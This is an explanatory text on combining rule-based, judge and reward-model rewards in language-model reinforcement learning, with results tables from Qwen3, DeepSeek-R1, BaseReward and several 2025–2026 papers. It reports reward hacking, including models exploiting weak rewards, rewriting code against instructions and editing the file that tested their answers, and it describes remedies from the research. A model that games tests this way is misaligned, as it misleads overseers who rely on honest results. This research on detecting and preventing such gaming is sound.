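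Trainers can also keep the rewards separate by using a checker for mathematics prompts and a judge for essay prompts, or by training on one reward after another. Each answer then has only one scorer, but both tasks still share the same weights. The balance between tasks can also shift, as it did in Evon's failed mix, where many of the checkable problems dropped out of training.

### Large runs with several rewards

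Developers of large models use both separate rewards and successive stages. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training its largest models in four stages. The models first imitated long reasoning, then trained with GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. A further imitation stage taught them to answer either with or without written reasoning. The final stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, with three kinds of reward. Rules checked properties such as format, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored answers against a reference, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored answers without a reference.

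These are the results for Qwen3-32B with written reasoning. ToolUse is the team's own test of calling external tools.

| Test | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | After further imitation | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
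| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

Chat, instruction following and tool use improved in both later stages, but scores in competition mathematics and programming fell by 2.4 and 2.7 points in total. The Qwen Team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model on complex problems, and it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

Most of the loss on AIME came from the imitation stage, which used no reward. The final stage lowered the score by only another half point, which is negligible on a test with 30 problems. When the same model answered without written reasoning, the final stage raised its scores from 28.5 to 31.0 on AIME and from 50.4 to 54.6 on GPQA Diamond. The mixture of rewards therefore didn't harm mathematics and science in general.

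DeepSeek-AI moved from rules alone, in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to a mixture. For DeepSeek-R1, the company started again from the pretrained model, with a small imitation stage followed by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, including the one for using a single language. It then ran a larger imitation stage on about 800,000 examples of reasoning and general tasks. In the final stage, rules scored the reasoning problems and reward models scored the general requests. The 2025 *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives results for each stage:

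| Test | R1-Zero | Small imitation stage | Rule-based rewards | Larger imitation stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

In the final stage, the chat scores rose sharply without any loss in mathematics or programming. Language models produced both the chat scores and the preference data used to train the helpfulness reward model, so part of the gain may reflect preferences these models share.

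The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek-AI added the general requests and preference rewards only for the last 400. It kept this part short because longer training on the preference rewards led to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems from Codeforces fell. The final stage's good results therefore depended on stopping early as well as on combining rewards.

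Neither table isolates the effect of combining rewards, because the supervised data also changed between stages. DeepSeek-R1's IFEval score was already 25 points above R1-Zero's after the small imitation stage, before any preference reward. A fair test would repeat the final stage with each reward alone, starting from the same model and using the same prompts.

The training of some newer models relies more on judges. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes how DeepSeek dropped reward models that output a single number when training DeepSeek-V4 and had the policy itself grade answers against rubrics. For Kimi K3, an agent writes a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament.

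### Different rewards on the same prompts

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on questions with known answers. One run rewarded only exact matches with the known answer. Another used only the score from BaseReward, their reward model. A third combined the two with a fallback:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer matches} \\ \sigma(\text{BaseReward score}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

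| Test | Before training | Rule | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 61.8 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| MME-RealWorld, perception | 45.2 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| MME-RealWorld, reasoning | 36.9 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 39.4 |
| V* (finding visual details) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-Wild (conversation) | 82.3 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| WildVision (conversation) | 48.4 | 46.4 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

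The rule improved mathematics and lowered both conversation scores, while the reward model did the reverse. Using both improved mathematics and both conversation scores. The combination matched or beat each single reward on eight of the paper's nine measures. The exception was V*, where it scored half a point below the reward model alone. This is the clearest evidence that combining two rewards can remove the trade-off between them.

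The conversation gains are a little surprising because the formula gives every matching answer a 1, so the reward model's scores affect only the other answers and can't reward clarity among the matching ones. The reward model may have helped in groups where no answer matched, since the rule alone would have provided no training signal. It may also have rewarded correct answers whose wording differed from the reference. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also covers one small model without repeated runs, so differences of about a point could be noise.

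Combining rewards can also improve accuracy less than using a single reward. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice medical questions generated from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which drug may treat which disease. With all 24,660 questions and no imitation stage, a reward for choosing the correct option raised accuracy from 64.98% to 70.18%, while a combination of four rewards reached only 68.44%.

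The three additional rewards scored the model's reasoning. The path reward depended on how many of the medical terms linking the question to its answer in the graph appeared in the reasoning. Another reward measured word overlap with a stronger model's reasoning. The last was meant to encourage orderly thinking but was easy to exploit, because the model could earn half of it just by writing more than 20 characters of reasoning, and the rest by using numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore".

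The gap of 1.74 points could be chance, since its standard error on 3,675 test questions is about 1.1 points. When Kansal and Jha trained on 10,000 questions, the combination was ahead, at 68.44% against 67.56%. The differences were much larger when reinforcement learning followed an imitation stage:

| Reward after imitation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.86% |
| Correct option only (1 or 0) | 79.46% |
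| Correct option only (0.1 or −1) | 79.54% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Path and correct option (1 or 0) | 68.03% |
| Path and correct option (0.1 or −1) | 82.20% |
| All four | 55.21% |

Kansal and Jha credit the best result to the heavier penalty for wrong answers. The GRPO formula makes this doubtful, because replacing rewards of 1 and 0 with 0.1 and −1 only widens the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 1.1. Without the path reward, the two versions gave almost the same accuracy, as the formula predicts. With the path reward, they differed by 14 points, which suggests training was unstable or the runs differed in some other way.

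The model wrote only two answers per question, which may have contributed to the instability. In a group of two, the higher-scoring answer gets the same advantage however small its lead. When both answers choose the same option, slightly tidier reasoning therefore earns the same advantage as a correct answer does over a wrong one. The collapse to 55.21% may have the same cause. The results show that a poor combination of rewards can seriously hurt performance, but they are weak evidence that a single reward is generally better.

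### More reliable scores for quality

A combination is only as good as its least reliable part, which is often the score for quality. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, break that score into rules that a language model can check separately. They showed DeepSeek-R1 256 pairs of answers with known preferences and asked it to justify each preference. It then extracted rules from its own reasoning and merged the duplicates, which left 1% to 2% of the original number. During training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct checked each answer against each rule, and the policy's reward was a reward model's score plus

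$$10 \times (\text{share of rules met}) - 7.5$$

Subtracting 7.5 makes no difference under GRPO, but the factor of 10 determines how much the rules count toward the reward. An answer that meets an additional 10% of the rules gains one point.

These are the results for Llama-3-8B against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Training | Win rate | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.2% | 10.8% |
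| Reward model | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Reward model, settings tuned for length | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Reward model and length penalty | 12.5% | 16.2% |
| Reward model and rules | 18.6% | 21.6% |

Some of the gain may come from brevity, because the checker counted a rule as met only if the answer was also concise. But a length penalty alone did much less, so the rules probably helped too. For MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, Wang and Xiong extracted rules from separate MT-Bench questions. The score for second replies rose from 7.38 to 7.83, but the score for first replies fell from 7.98 to 7.88.

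Agnihotri and Kapoor instead try to give the judge's score a fixed meaning. Their judge estimates the probability $p$ that a final answer is correct without seeing the reference. They average its estimates over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust the result:

$$r = \sigma\Big(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\Big)$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that answers with a reward of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. This calibration makes scores comparable across prompts. Because the adjusted score always rises with $p$, calibration can't change which answer in a group scores highest, but it does change the gaps between scores. Those gaps affect the size of the updates because the version of GRPO that Agnihotri and Kapoor used doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

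They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 5,600 mathematics problems for 100 steps with each reward:

| Reward | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, calibrated in the same way | 75.5% |
| Judge trained for such decisions, calibrated | 76.8% |
| Known answer | 76.9% |

Rewarding the model with the calibrated judge worked as well as rewarding it with the known answers. The random reward did almost nothing, so this gain can't be an example of the random-reward effect in Qwen2.5-Math. The calibrated judge's lead over the ordinary judge is within the noise. The ordinary judge was built on the same 27-billion-parameter model and received the same calibration, so the result doesn't show what calibration adds. The experiment had one run per reward, and the calibrated judge is a product of FuturixAI, the company that ran the experiment.

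A further experiment combined the judge with known answers on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong one earned up to 0.5, depending on how much of the solution came before the first error the judge found. This is a fallback like the one in *BaseReward*, except that a wrong answer can never earn nearly as much as a correct one.

Between 42% and 51% of the groups contained no correct answer, so the model could not have learned from them using known answers alone. But the combination reached 75.7% on MATH-500, only slightly more than the 75.3% from known answers alone, while the judge alone reached 74.1%. The judge was overconfident on these problems. The average probability it assigned to an answer being correct was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A judge calibrated on ordinary problems may therefore need new labels for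 hard ones.

### When one reward is easier to earn

Two accurate rewards can still conflict if one is easier to earn. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on grade-school mathematics with the sum of two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. The model optimized too heavily for the format, and its accuracy suffered.

Their remedy, gradient regularization, leaves the rewards alone and changes the training objective to

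$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ measures how steeply the reward changes with the model's weights $\theta$. The penalty steers training toward regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that errors in a scorer often produce narrow peaks. For example, a few odd brackets may persuade a judge to give a wrong answer full marks, although answers that are nearly the same score badly. A high score across a broad region is less likely to be an accident of this kind.

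They measured true accuracy on GSM8K after training with either the two rules or a version in which a language-model judge replaced the rule for correctness:

| Training | Rules, 0.5B model | Rules, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
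| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization worked best in all four settings, and its advantage was largest with the judge. With the two rules, adherence to the format ended slightly lower than without regularization, so the method shifted the trade-off toward accuracy but didn't remove it. The extra computation is small. In one setup, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

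A similar conflict can arise within a single reward, between easy and hard problems. With no penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest group of MATH questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while its accuracy on the easiest questions stayed high. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest group reached 16.2%.

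The theory behind the method assumes continuous outputs, but a language model chooses discrete tokens. The method also can't help when a scorer is consistently wrong over a broad region, and it could make the problem worse by favoring that region. A judge's general preference for long answers might be such an error.

### Human examples behind a gate

People can often show what they want more easily than they can write it down as a rule or a rubric. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use example answers to supply what a check leaves out. While the policy trains, they train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell its answers from the examples. The reward is a gate:

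$$r = c \times D$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the answer is one of the examples. Because the discriminator keeps training, it soon learns to recognize a trick that becomes common in the policy's answers, and the trick stops earning much reward.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to repair faulty programs. Training with the tests as the only reward improved accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs, against the instructions in its prompt. Training on the discriminator's score alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. With the gate, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone, and the edits were similar in size to those made by people.

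In a story-writing experiment, the model's story passed the check if a judge preferred it to a human one. Training with this gate raised the share of stories preferred by a different, stronger judge from 2% to 22%. Training with the judge alone did slightly better on this measure but produced much less varied stories than the gate did. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories.

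Damani and colleagues also tested whether the method prevents reward hacking. Their model had to reach a target number by arithmetic, but it could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated in 10% of them. With the test as the only reward, the model cheated in more than 96% of cases at every KL weight they tried. With the gate, it cheated in 1%, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

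A sum of the same two scores did worse than the gate on this task, though about as well on program repair. A made-up group of four answers shows why the sum can do worse. One answer is an honest success, one passes by cheating, and two are honest failures. The discriminator gives each honest answer 0.6 and the cheating one 0.02. The sums are 1.6, 1.02, 0.6 and 0.6, so the cheating answer is above the mean of 0.955 and training reinforces it. The products are 0.6, 0.02, 0 and 0, so the cheating answer is below the mean of 0.155.

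The discriminator can also learn to rely on the wrong features. When it received complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated widely during training. Training was steadier when the discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead, but then somebody has to decide in advance which qualities matter. The method also needs many examples, between 15,000 and 25,000 per task in these experiments.
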